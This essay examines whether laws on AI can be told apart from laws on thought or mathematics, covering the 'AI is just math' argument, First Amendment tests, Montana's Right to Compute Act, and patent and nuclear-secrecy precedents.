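# Does regulating AI differ in law from regulating thought or mathematics?

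## What do people mean when they say code or mathematics cannot be illegal?

AI regulation is law that controls how people build, release and use artificial intelligence systems. A rule might require a developer to test a system before selling it, limit the computing power used to build it, or forbid particular uses. A common objection to all such rules is that an AI system is only software, software is only mathematics, and no government can make mathematics illegal. In the United States, the objection usually relies on the First Amendment to the Constitution, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech.

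The argument's best-known advocate is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In March 2024 he posted, "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, quotes that post alongside one from 2023, in which Andreessen called the regulation of AI the foundation of "a new totalitarianism" and defined AI, in brackets, as "math". In a long essay of June 2023, which Fortune covered in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (2023), he also warned against letting "thought police" suppress the technology.

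Andreessen also says that officials have threatened to do what the slogan rules out. In May 2024 he and Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, met senior White House staff. Andreessen described the meeting to the New York Times in January 2025, in an interview that Mind Matters excerpted in *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. He said the staff planned to leave AI to two or three large companies under direct government control. By his account, the two investors asked how anyone could control open-source AI, since it was "just math and code on the internet", and the staff replied that the government had classified "entire areas of physics" in the Cold War and could do the same for mathematics or AI. Horowitz described the exchange differently to AWG in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). In his version, he said that regulating models meant "outlawing math in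 some way", and an official answered, "Yes, we can do that."

Both accounts come from the same side of the meetings, and neither names the official. TechCrunch, in *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), cautioned that nobody knew how the other participants remembered the meetings, and that the administration's public measures were milder than the plan Andreessen described. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed the story more directly in an interview that Fox Business reported in *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*: "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." Altman said OpenAI had met with the administration and other companies and had never heard a plan to let only a few firms build AI. His denial does not address the remark about physics.

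Even so, the story has lasted. At the start of March 2026, David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen telling it. His post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Andreessen now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the think tank CSIS.

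Hays reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered the slogan at a conference in November 2024 by asking, "Isn't your brain just math?" Neurons sum up signals, he argued, so by the same reasoning nobody should have feared Hitler. This works as a reply to the word "just", because if everything is mathematics, calling AI mathematics gives no reason to treat it differently from anything else. But a lawyer on Andreessen's side could respond that books are just ink, and American law still gives them special treatment because of what people do with them. Whether Amodei's reply succeeds therefore depends on what the slogan is supposed to claim.

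### Four different claims

Someone who says that mathematics cannot be illegal may mean that a ban would be conceptually impossible, futile or unconstitutional, or that nobody can draw a line between an idea and its use. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against another, yet advocates move between them, often within a few sentences. In Andreessen's account of the White House meeting, the worry was about control, which is a point about futility, while in Horowitz's it was about outlawing mathematics.

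No legislature can make a theorem false, so the claim that mathematics cannot be illegal is partly right. But a law is an instruction to people with a penalty attached, and people publish mathematics, run it on machines and sell the results. A single enforceable law against running or sharing some program is enough to refute the claim, and laws on malicious software are a familiar example. Horowitz concedes much of this in saying that regulators are either outlawing parts of mathematics or telling people that they "can't do enough math". The second is very different from the first, because a limit on how much computation a company performs leaves everyone free to know, prove and teach every theorem.

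The futility argument is a claim about enforcement. The Washington Examiner's *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult — or Even Impossible* applies it to open models, whose developers could live anywhere and which anyone with an internet connection can modify after release. Horowitz adds that the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb despite the secrecy around it. But no law achieves perfect compliance, so to refute the argument a government only needs to show that a rule delays the activity, makes it more expensive, or keeps out most of the people who would otherwise take part. Soviet spies did get the bomb's design, but secrecy may still have delayed the Soviet program, and it may have kept the design from countries with no spies at Los Alamos. Enforcement also depends on what is being regulated. A file that thousands of people have copied is nearly impossible to recover, whereas the chips in Andreessen's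 post are physical goods that someone has to make, ship and install.

In *LLMs and SCOTUS* (2026), the economist Bryan Caplan makes the constitutional claim about as strongly as anyone has. He argues that the leading AI systems are large language models, that they produce words, and that the Supreme Court protects words more strongly than it ever has. He concludes that nearly all regulation of AI is illegal, and that the government has no more right to regulate AI than to regulate the New York Times. He nonetheless bets that the Court would side with the government. A reader replied under the post that only the output is speech, while most proposed rules concern conduct such as safety testing or the handling of data. The newspaper comparison is also weaker than it looks, since publishers and booksellers must obey many general laws. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that enforcing a public-health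 rule against a building did not raise a First Amendment issue merely because the occupants sold books there. A court would refute Caplan's claim by upholding a substantial AI rule, either because the thing regulated is not speech or because the government's reasons are good enough.

The remaining claim is that no line can be drawn. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argues that American law should go on treating the tools of knowledge production as "legally inseparable from the knowledge itself", as it does with the printing press. The worry is real for software, because the same file can both explain a method to a reader and carry it out. Refuting the claim would take more than one counterexample. It would require a distinction that judges can apply to actual disputes with tolerable consistency, though the distinction could still hold if some borderline cases were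 hard to decide.

Horowitz ends by calling the restriction of knowledge "a very dangerous idea in general". This is a claim about policy, so it could be correct even if every legal version of the slogan failed, but courts do not strike down laws for being unwise.

### Seven things a law might restrict

In these arguments, "AI" refers to things that have little in common. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a model called Juniper that answers chemistry questions and can order laboratory supplies.

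Juniper, an AI model, starts as an engineer's thought about how such a model might learn faster. She turns the thought into an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, and proves a theorem about it. Next she writes source code, the program text that people write and read, which other software translates into object code, the form a machine can run. Her company then runs the program on several thousand chips for three months. This training run needs a building, a large supply of electricity and a lot of money. It produces a file of model weights, many billions of numbers that determine how Juniper turns inputs into outputs. Nobody wrote those numbers or can read them like a page of text. When a student asks Juniper which solvent will clean a flask, it answers. Finally, a laboratory uses Juniper as an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software or machines, and it orders forty litres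 of acetone on the laboratory's account.

A legislature could aim at any of these.

| What the law restricts | An imagined rule |
|---|---|
| A thought | The engineer may not think about faster training |
| A theorem or algorithm | She may not publish her proof without official consent |
| Source code | The company may not post its training program online |
| Model weights | The company may not send the file abroad |
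| A training run | The company must notify a regulator before using more than a set amount of computation |
| An answer | The company may not let Juniper explain how to make a nerve agent |
| An agent's act | The company must pay for any damage that Juniper's purchases cause |

The rule about thinking is monstrous, but the rule about damages is ordinary. Much of the slogan's appeal comes from the rules at the top of the table, while most actual proposals resemble those lower down. Some of the lower rules may still be open to challenge, because an answer is near the bottom of the table and looks more like speech than the weights do.

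### How a court sorts a free-speech case

American courts work through a series of questions about a particular rule and a particular activity, rather than asking in the abstract whether mathematics can be illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) lays out those questions for members of Congress.

The first question is coverage, meaning whether free-speech law applies to an activity at all. It plainly applies to speech and writing, to photographs and films, and to creating and distributing them. It also applies to some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. If an activity isn't covered, a court asks at most whether the rule is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose, which is easy for the government to show. Protection is the separate question of whether the First Amendment shields a covered activity from a particular restriction. The claim that "code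 is speech" settles coverage at most, though people who make it often write as though it ended the argument. If a court decided that Juniper's weights were speech, it would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protected them from the restriction, and the company could lose.

Protection depends heavily on whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule, such as a ban on chemistry answers about nerve agents, applies because of what someone says. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on the noise from Juniper's data centre, applies regardless of what anyone says. The ACLU's *First Amendment 101* (2026) also counts laws that target speech by its function or purpose as content-based, which could matter a great deal for software. But in a 2022 case about billboards, the Supreme Court declined to treat every rule based on the function of speech as content-based.

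Content-based rules normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even where the advice consisted only of words. Content-neutral rules usually face intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the rule serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not burden much more speech than necessary. A city's control of the volume of concerts in a park can meet this standard.

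Under either test the government has to bring evidence. Futility therefore becomes a legal argument, because a rule that restricts speech and accomplishes nothing would be hard to defend. According to the Congressional Research Service, a government that restricts speech as a precaution must show that the problem is serious and that the rule will contribute materially to solving it. That could be hard to show for AI laws that rest on forecasts of harm.

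A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops expression before it happens, including a requirement to get permission to publish. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterwards. If the engineer must send her proof to an agency and wait for permission to publish it, that is a prior restraint even if the agency always agrees.

### The burning draft card

Many AI rules would regulate conduct and incidentally burden expression. The standard test for such rules comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). On 31 March 1966, David Paul O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. He later told the jury that he had wanted to win others over to his antiwar beliefs. The jury convicted him under a 1965 amendment to the draft law, which punished anyone who "knowingly destroys" or "knowingly mutilates" a card. An appeals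 court found the amendment unconstitutional, reasoning that regulations already required men to keep their cards, so Congress must have been singling out protesters. The Supreme Court disagreed and reinstated the original judgment and sentence.

Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion accepts a rule of this kind on four conditions:

1. The rule is "within the constitutional power of the Government". Congress has the power to raise armies.
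2. It "furthers an important or substantial governmental interest". The cards proved that a man had registered, helped him and his draft board to communicate, and reminded him to report a change of address.
3. That interest is "unrelated to the suppression of free expression". The draft system loses a card whatever the person burning it meant to convey.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is "no greater than is essential" to the interest. The justices could think of no more precise way to keep the cards in existence than a ban on destroying them.

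Courts have since relaxed the last condition, so a rule need not be the least restrictive one available. The third condition usually decides the case. If O'Brien had burned the card alone in a kitchen, he would have broken the same law and done the same harm to the draft. The Court said he was convicted only for the "noncommunicative impact" of his act. It contrasted a 1931 case, *Stromberg v. California*, in which a state had punished people for displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organised government. The harm that state feared came from the message, so the law failed the test. For any rule about Juniper, one can likewise ask whether the harm would occur if nobody read or understood anything.

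O'Brien had also argued that Congress meant to silence dissent, and the committee reports did complain of "defiant" card-burning. The Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law because of what some legislators had said about it. Opponents of an AI law will therefore gain little under *O'Brien* by citing a sponsor's careless speech. Justice John Harlan joined the opinion but said he would still consider First Amendment challenges to the rare rule that entirely prevents a speaker from reaching a significant audience, even though it burdens speech only incidentally. That exception did not help O'Brien, who had many other ways to make his point.

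Under *O'Brien*, people cannot turn conduct into speech by announcing that they mean something by it. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state also cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to practise "conversion therapy" on minors, and it defended the law as a regulation of treatment. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor, only talked with clients. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the law as applied to her regulated speech based on viewpoint, even though most of its other applications might concern physical conduct.

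Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in his opinion that a rule counts as regulating speech only incidentally in two situations. In one, it restricts words because they are integrally related to unlawful conduct, as with an offer to sell contraband. In the other, it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content, as when a ban on outdoor fires applies to someone burning a flag.

The same statute can therefore regulate conduct in one case and speech in another. Suppose Ohio makes it a crime to assist in the production of nerve agents. If Juniper buys the ingredients for a customer and the state prosecutes the company, the case is about a purchase. If Juniper only explains the chemistry, and if its answers count as speech at all, the company can insist that the court consider only how the statute applies to that explanation. Ohio would then have to show that the explanation was integral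 to someone's crime, or else face strict scrutiny.

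## Does freedom of thought include a right to use computers?

Freedom of thought is the right to hold ideas and beliefs without government control or punishment. Human rights law gives it the strongest protection, so a political movement for a "right to compute" argues that this protection should extend to the computers people use to think.

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) covers freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interpreted the article in *General comment No. 22* (1993), which separates having a belief from manifesting it in worship, practice or teaching. Governments may restrict manifestations by law when this is necessary for public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. They may place no limits "whatsoever" on thought itself, even in a public emergency. This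 absolute protection is narrow. It doesn't extend to ritual objects or distinctive clothing, which the committee counts as manifestations even though a believer may need them at least as much as a programmer needs a computer.

Governments can protect freedom of thought absolutely because a thought that stays in someone's head does nothing to anyone else, so they never have to weigh the right against public safety. They would have to if "thought" came to include equipment such as computers.

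The United States joined the treaty in 1992 but declared that people could not enforce these articles directly in American courts. The Constitution doesn't mention freedom of thought, so its protection in the United States comes mostly from Supreme Court decisions on the First Amendment.

### Controlling minds and punishing acts

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film. They watched the films, decided they were obscene and arrested him, and a jury convicted him of possessing them. Georgia argued that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction, and Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the American constitutional tradition rebels at "giving government the power to control men's minds".

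*Stanley v. Georgia* is the most helpful precedent for a right to compute, because the Court protected a physical object for the sake of what went on in its owner's head. But the Court said in a footnote that governments may still forbid people to possess drugs, guns or stolen goods. In 1990 it let Ohio punish the possession of child pornography at home, because the state was protecting children and wasn't trying to control the viewer's mind. The protection in *Stanley* therefore depends on why the government wants to take the object away.

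In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that appeared to show children in sexual situations, including computer-made images that involved no child. The government had argued, among other things, that such images might encourage abusers. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the right to think is the beginning of freedom", and that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough reason to ban speech. A law that kept people from using an AI model because of the ideas it might give them would face the same objection.

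Criminal law can nonetheless take account of what people think. Whether a killing is murder or an accident often depends on what the defendant intended. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), Todd Mitchell had urged a group to attack a boy because he was white, and the group beat the boy into a coma. The usual maximum sentence was two years, but a state law raised it to seven because Mitchell had chosen his victim by race. He argued that the extra time punished his bigotry. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the law applied only to people who had committed a crime and judges had always considered motive in sentencing. It added that a judge may not lengthen a sentence for abstract beliefs that have nothing to do with the offence.

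The engineer who built Juniper may therefore think about nerve agents without committing an offence. But if she has Juniper buy the ingredients, a prosecutor can use her notes to prove her intent.

### The notebook argument

A January 2025 petition for an amendment to the US Constitution, *Petition for Congress and all State Legislatures*, states the movement's central claim: "As the press amplifies speech, so compute augments thought." In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly treats the computer as a successor to the abacus and the slide rule, which also amplified human cognition.

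A tool can amplify thought without being part of it, and neither text gives much reason to treat computers as part of thought. A better argument comes from the extended-mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. It holds that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the body. In their example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they concluded that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They didn't think every useful object qualified, but Otto always has the notebook at hand, trusts it automatically, and wrote down its contents because he had already accepted them.

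Applied to law, the argument would be roughly that *Stanley* protects a film because taking it away is a means of controlling a mind, and taking away Otto's notebook controls his mind more directly. Many people now keep their memories on a phone and can't do their work without a computer, so on this view a government that controlled access to computing could control what they are able to think. Similarly, a ban on pencil and paper would prevent people from doing most mathematics, even though it left their brains untouched.

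The idea has gained some support in human rights law. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, a report to the UN General Assembly, noted that a growing number of the people he consulted believed that diaries, search histories and the contents of smartphones might themselves be thought. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, warned that absolute protection for such things would cause complications, for instance in the justice system, and pointed out that the right to privacy already protects them to a lesser degree. American law also relies on privacy. Since 2014, police have generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest.

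Shaheed also found that international law does not define "thought", so the treaty's wording does not rule out the notebook argument. But few courts have considered the question, and the argument weakens as the computing becomes less like Otto's notebook.

Using a laptop to work out a budget is fairly close to Otto's case, but Juniper's training run is not. For much of those three months the engineer is asleep or thinking about something else. When the run ends, she can't read the weights, let alone say she already believed what is in them. A lot of human thinking is automatic too, and Shaheed's report mentions the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast, largely unconscious thought, but that thinking still belongs to somebody. If no person ever comes to hold the result of a computation, it is hard to say whose thought a law against that computation would interrupt.

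Effects on other people cause a different problem. When Juniper orders forty litres of acetone, the supplier is paid and delivers it. If Juniper were part of its user's mind, the order would be a thought, and absolute protection would remove the rule that makes the company pay for damage. The movement doesn't claim this. Barkley and Chinault's *Right to compute explained* describes the right as "not a right to break the law". That is sensible, but it gives up the absolute protection that made freedom of thought attractive. Being part of a person wouldn't confer immunity either, since the law punishes people for punching others even though an arm is more clearly part of someone than a laptop is.

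Large-scale computing also uses resources that other people need. Drew (2026), in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, reported a Montana planning director's comparison of the backup generation for one 37-megawatt data centre with the needs of every household in Missoula. A county that limits such a building because of its demand for power and water is not trying to change anyone's mind. (A cap on training as such raises separate First Amendment questions, mainly about expression.)

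The argument is strongest for private use. Barkley and Chinault imagine a state that forbids a family to run a local AI system without special approval because the system is too powerful. If the state feared that the system would give the family bad ideas, *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* would both count heavily against the restriction. If it feared that the system could break into the neighbours' bank accounts, the footnote about guns would be more relevant.

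### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's governor signed the first right-to-compute law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The enrolled text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), does not mention freedom of thought. Its findings state that the rights to property and freedom of expression in the state constitution include "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) shows that the Act is now in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property.

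The Act defines "computational resources" very broadly, as any tools, systems or infrastructure, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that facilitate computation or the storage or use of information. Its listed examples include hardware, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. Read literally, the definition covers both Otto's notebook and a data centre, so the Act avoids the problem of deciding which machines are close enough to a mind.

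The operative section applies to government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use these resources privately "for lawful purposes". Such actions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the language of strict scrutiny, whereas American courts usually uphold economic regulation of property if it has a rational basis. Moving ordinary business equipment from the test that is easiest for the government to meet to the hardest one in effect creates a new right, although Barkley writes that a right to compute "doesn't create a new right".

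The Act's effect depends partly on an ambiguous clause. The operative section describes the restrictions and then adds "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". Those words could mean that every restriction on computing infringes these rights, or that the Act covers only the restrictions that do. On the narrower reading, an owner would have to prove a constitutional violation first, and the Act would add little to the constitution. The Act's findings support the broader reading, because they apply the same test to "any restrictions" without the extra clause.

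The Act also names four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centres, such as excessive noise

The list isn't exhaustive. A government relying on one of these interests can show that its interest is compelling more easily than it could under ordinary strict scrutiny, but it must still show that no less restrictive rule would work.

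The Act also requires anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure, wholly or in part, to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognised standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The duty begins "after deploying the system", and the Act sets no deadline or penalty. A system is critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. Chatbots that answer questions are exempt if their terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

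The original version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required operators to test their fallback plans and to be able to disable an AI system's control of a facility and return it to people within a reasonable time. Legislators removed both duties. They also broadened the grounds for restrictions. The original allowed restrictions only for public health or safety, while the final text accepts any interest "of the highest order in protecting the public".

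### Is the right circular?

Suppose Montana made it a crime to run an AI model on more than ten chips at home. A prosecutor could then argue that because running the model was a crime, the owner had no lawful purpose and the Act didn't apply. If a court accepted this argument, the right would disappear whenever a government restricted it.

A court would probably reject that reading, because judges avoid interpretations that leave a statute without effect. The Supreme Court dealt with similar language in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), where it described a right to keep guns for lawful purposes such as self-defence and struck down a handgun ban, even though the ban made having the gun illegal. The sensible test is whether the owner's purpose would be lawful without the challenged rule. Under that test, sorting family photographs on eleven chips would be a lawful purpose, but using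 them to steal passwords would not.

This keeps the right from being circular, but only for rules about tools. If a legislature outlaws the purpose itself, say by making it a crime to design nerve agents by any means, it can argue that the Act does not apply. Supporters may accept that, as Barkley wants laws to punish harmful conduct and leave "generalized capability" alone. The difficult cases would be purposes that describe the tool. If a statute forbade "training a model able to design nerve agents", judges might disagree about whether it banned a purpose or a tool.

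### Why Montana cannot bind Congress

Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. If Congress required a licence to train large models, a company in Montana would need one despite the Montana Act. The Act doesn't attempt to prevent this, since it defines a government entity as a unit of state or local government and disclaims any effect on federal laws. The company could still challenge the requirement under the First Amendment, but the Act would give it no additional argument.

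The Act can't bind future Montana legislatures either, because a later statute can repeal or override an earlier one. In an August 2026 guest column in the Flathead Beacon, a lawmaker announced a request for a 2027 bill to ban large data centres statewide. An opponent of the ban could cite the Act's finding that the right is already in the state constitution, but courts interpret the constitution and needn't accept the legislature's view.

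The petition's federal amendment would bind Congress. Under it, the people's right to acquire and use computation resources "shall not be infringed", with no mention of lawful purposes or compelling interests. Adopting it would ordinarily require approval by two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

### Other states and the courts

Montana still appears to be the only state with such a law. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted a version called the *Right to Compute Act* in August 2025. The bill's summary bases the right on property alone.

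New Hampshire came closest to following. Its House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026 after a committee voted 17–0 against it, according to FastDemocracy's *CACR 6* (2025). An ordinary bill won a 15–0 committee vote and passed the House in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Public comments were 96 to 11 against the bill, according to NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026).

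In Ohio, where Juniper's imagined makers live, the bill was still in its House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's page for the *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. Barkley and Chinault list another bill in South Carolina. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that a measure in Idaho failed in committee and that critics feared these laws would mostly help large companies resist state and local rules.

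Data centres have since lost political support. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 11% of data-centre bills in the 2026 legislatures created or increased incentives, compared with about 32% in an earlier set.

No court seems to have applied the Montana Act yet, but a moratorium in Missoula County could be challenged under it. In July 2026 the county's commissioners voted unanimously to stop data-centre construction and expansion for a year. Drew reported that they cited noise, heat, air quality, water and energy use. A developer could argue that a complete pause is broader than necessary, and that heavy demand for electricity isn't a common-law nuisance. The county could answer that the Act protects the use of computational resources "by its owner or invitees", and that an unbuilt data centre has no owner. That answer would be weaker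 against the owner of an existing centre who wanted to expand it.

Montana has a clearer rule for cryptocurrency mining. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) bars local governments from excluding mining businesses from industrial zones. The Right to Compute Act has no equivalent provision for data centres, so a judge would have to decide how its general test applies to zoning.

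Other Montana disputes have gone to court over procedure. A judge in Yellowstone County ruled that campaigners had missed the signature deadline for a data-centre initiative, according to KXLF's *Judge rules deadline has passed for signatures*. Drew's (2026) *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit* reports that a suit there also concerns a signature deadline.

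In Texas, which has no right-to-compute law, opponents of Hill County's construction moratorium have sued in federal court for $100 million. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes their suit as a takings claim, meaning they want the government to pay for depriving them of property.

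## Can a government restrict mathematics or scientific ideas?

American law restricts a few scientific ideas, but it restricts the use of ideas far more often. Patent judges have the longest experience of distinguishing an idea from its use. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Nobody can patent a mathematical formula, but many inventions depend on one, so judges must decide whether an applicant has invented something or is only claiming the mathematics.

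### Formulas in patent law

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), two engineers tried to patent a method of converting numbers from one binary format to another, without limiting their claim to any particular machine or purpose. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the method had no real use outside a computer, so a patent on using it in computers would in effect have been a patent on the algorithm.

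In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), Dale Flook sought a narrower patent on a formula for updating the alarm limits on a chemical process, meaning the temperatures or pressures at which a warning should sound. He claimed the formula only for that industrial use, but he lost too because it was the only new part. Justice John Paul Stevens observed that otherwise someone could patent the Pythagorean theorem by adding a final step about surveying.

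The inventors in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) won their patent case by five votes to four. Rubber makers already had an equation for rubber's curing time, but they couldn't tell how hot the mould was inside, so they often opened the press too early or too late. The inventors measured the temperature constantly and had a computer redo the calculation and open the press at the right moment. Their patent left everyone else free to use the equation for other things.

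American courts now use a test from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). A judge asks whether the applicant is claiming an abstract idea and, if so, whether the rest of the claim turns that idea into an inventive application. Alice Corp.'s patents covered a computer that acted as a go-between in financial trades, so that neither side could take the other's money without paying. The justices unanimously found that this was an old idea and that an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

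British law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs from patents only when someone claims them "as such". In *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court applied those words to a neural network that recommends music. Emotional Perception had trained it to place tracks close together if people would describe them in similar emotional terms. The justices decided that a neural network is a computer program, but that the company hadn't claimed a program as such, because its claims involved physical hardware. They sent the application back to the patent office, which still had to consider whether the system was inventive.

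These cases are evidence against the claim that nobody can separate an idea from its use, since judges have been doing it for more than fifty years, though not neatly. Flook and the rubber inventors both used a formula in an industrial process, and four justices thought neither should get a patent. American patent lawyers often complain that they can't predict what counts as an abstract idea under *Alice*, while in Britain a mention of hardware now gets most applicants past the exclusion.

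Patent law also has a different purpose from laws that censor or ban ideas. The Supreme Court has held that formulas can't be patented because they are basic tools of science that no private owner should control. That rule protects the engineer who designed Juniper's training algorithm from a rival who claims to own it, but it gives her no right against a government that wants her to keep her theorem secret.

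Like the laws on malicious software, patents can stop people from running mathematics. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) explains that RSA, a widely used encryption method, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from their product is very hard. RSA's inventors announced it in 1977, and an American patent covered it from 1983 to 2000. During those years anyone could read, teach or try to break the algorithm, but an American company that put it in a product without a licence risked a lawsuit.

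### Information that is born secret

Secrecy law can restrict the idea itself, but most American secrets are the government's own. President Obama's 2009 order on classification, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The order lists cryptology among the subjects they may classify, but forbids them to classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. If the engineer in Ohio proves a theorem about codes with her own company's money, an official can't classify it under this order.

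The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, goes much further. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing nuclear material, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The Act makes no exception for private work. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone would have created Restricted Data, even if no official knew. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

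This may be what the White House official meant, in Marc Andreessen's account, by saying that the government had classified "entire areas of physics". If so, the remark was exaggerated. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers at AI safety organisations, points out that scientists had openly discovered the basic physics of the bomb over the preceding decades. But the Act shows that Congress has claimed the power to make a subject secret wherever the information comes from. Only one court has directly addressed whether the First Amendment allows this.

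### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that facts in the public domain could become Restricted Data once someone combined them in the right way.

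Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only one other justice joined his concurring opinion, but lawyers commonly treat those words as the test for a prior restraint on national security grounds.

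Judge Robert Warren decided that Morland's article met the test. He didn't think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since few countries have the industrial base to build a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He also noted that the Pentagon Papers were about past events, and that Congress had passed a law against disclosure in this case. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would harm free speech, but that people might die in a nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish, making their right to free speech moot. He issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979.

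The magazine appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments that September. Days later a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter with much the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

No higher court ruled on the injunction, so each side can cite the case. Supporters of secrecy can say that a judge once stopped an American magazine from publishing a privately written article about science. Opponents can say that the order lasted about six months, binds no other court and failed to keep the secret. Mark and Scher write that the law on born secrets has gone nearly unchallenged since then, partly because the government avoids testing it. Prosecuting someone for revealing a secret may require the government to reveal more of it in court.

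### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Congress has never passed a born-secret rule for cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has therefore had to rely on other laws and on persuasion.

In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineers' association to warn that its members might violate arms-export rules by presenting cryptography papers at an upcoming conference. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Professor Martin Hellman presented two graduate students' work in the students' place. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep a cipher device secret, and gave a similar order to the Seattle inventors of a voice scrambler. Davida and the inventors went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders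 within months.

The same year, lawyers at the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. That was the executive branch's own legal opinion about mathematics with obvious military value. (Courts considered the rules for encryption software in the 1990s.)

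The NSA then tried to reach an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the agency before publication but be free to ignore its advice. Davida, a panel member, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. Because researchers could publish anyway, there was no prior restraint to challenge.

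### Secret inventions

The Patent Office issued its secrecy orders to Davida and the Seattle inventors under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention might harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government didn't fund the work and has no stake in it. An inventor who violates the order by disclosing the invention commits a crime. Inventors can claim compensation, but only if they prove actual damage.

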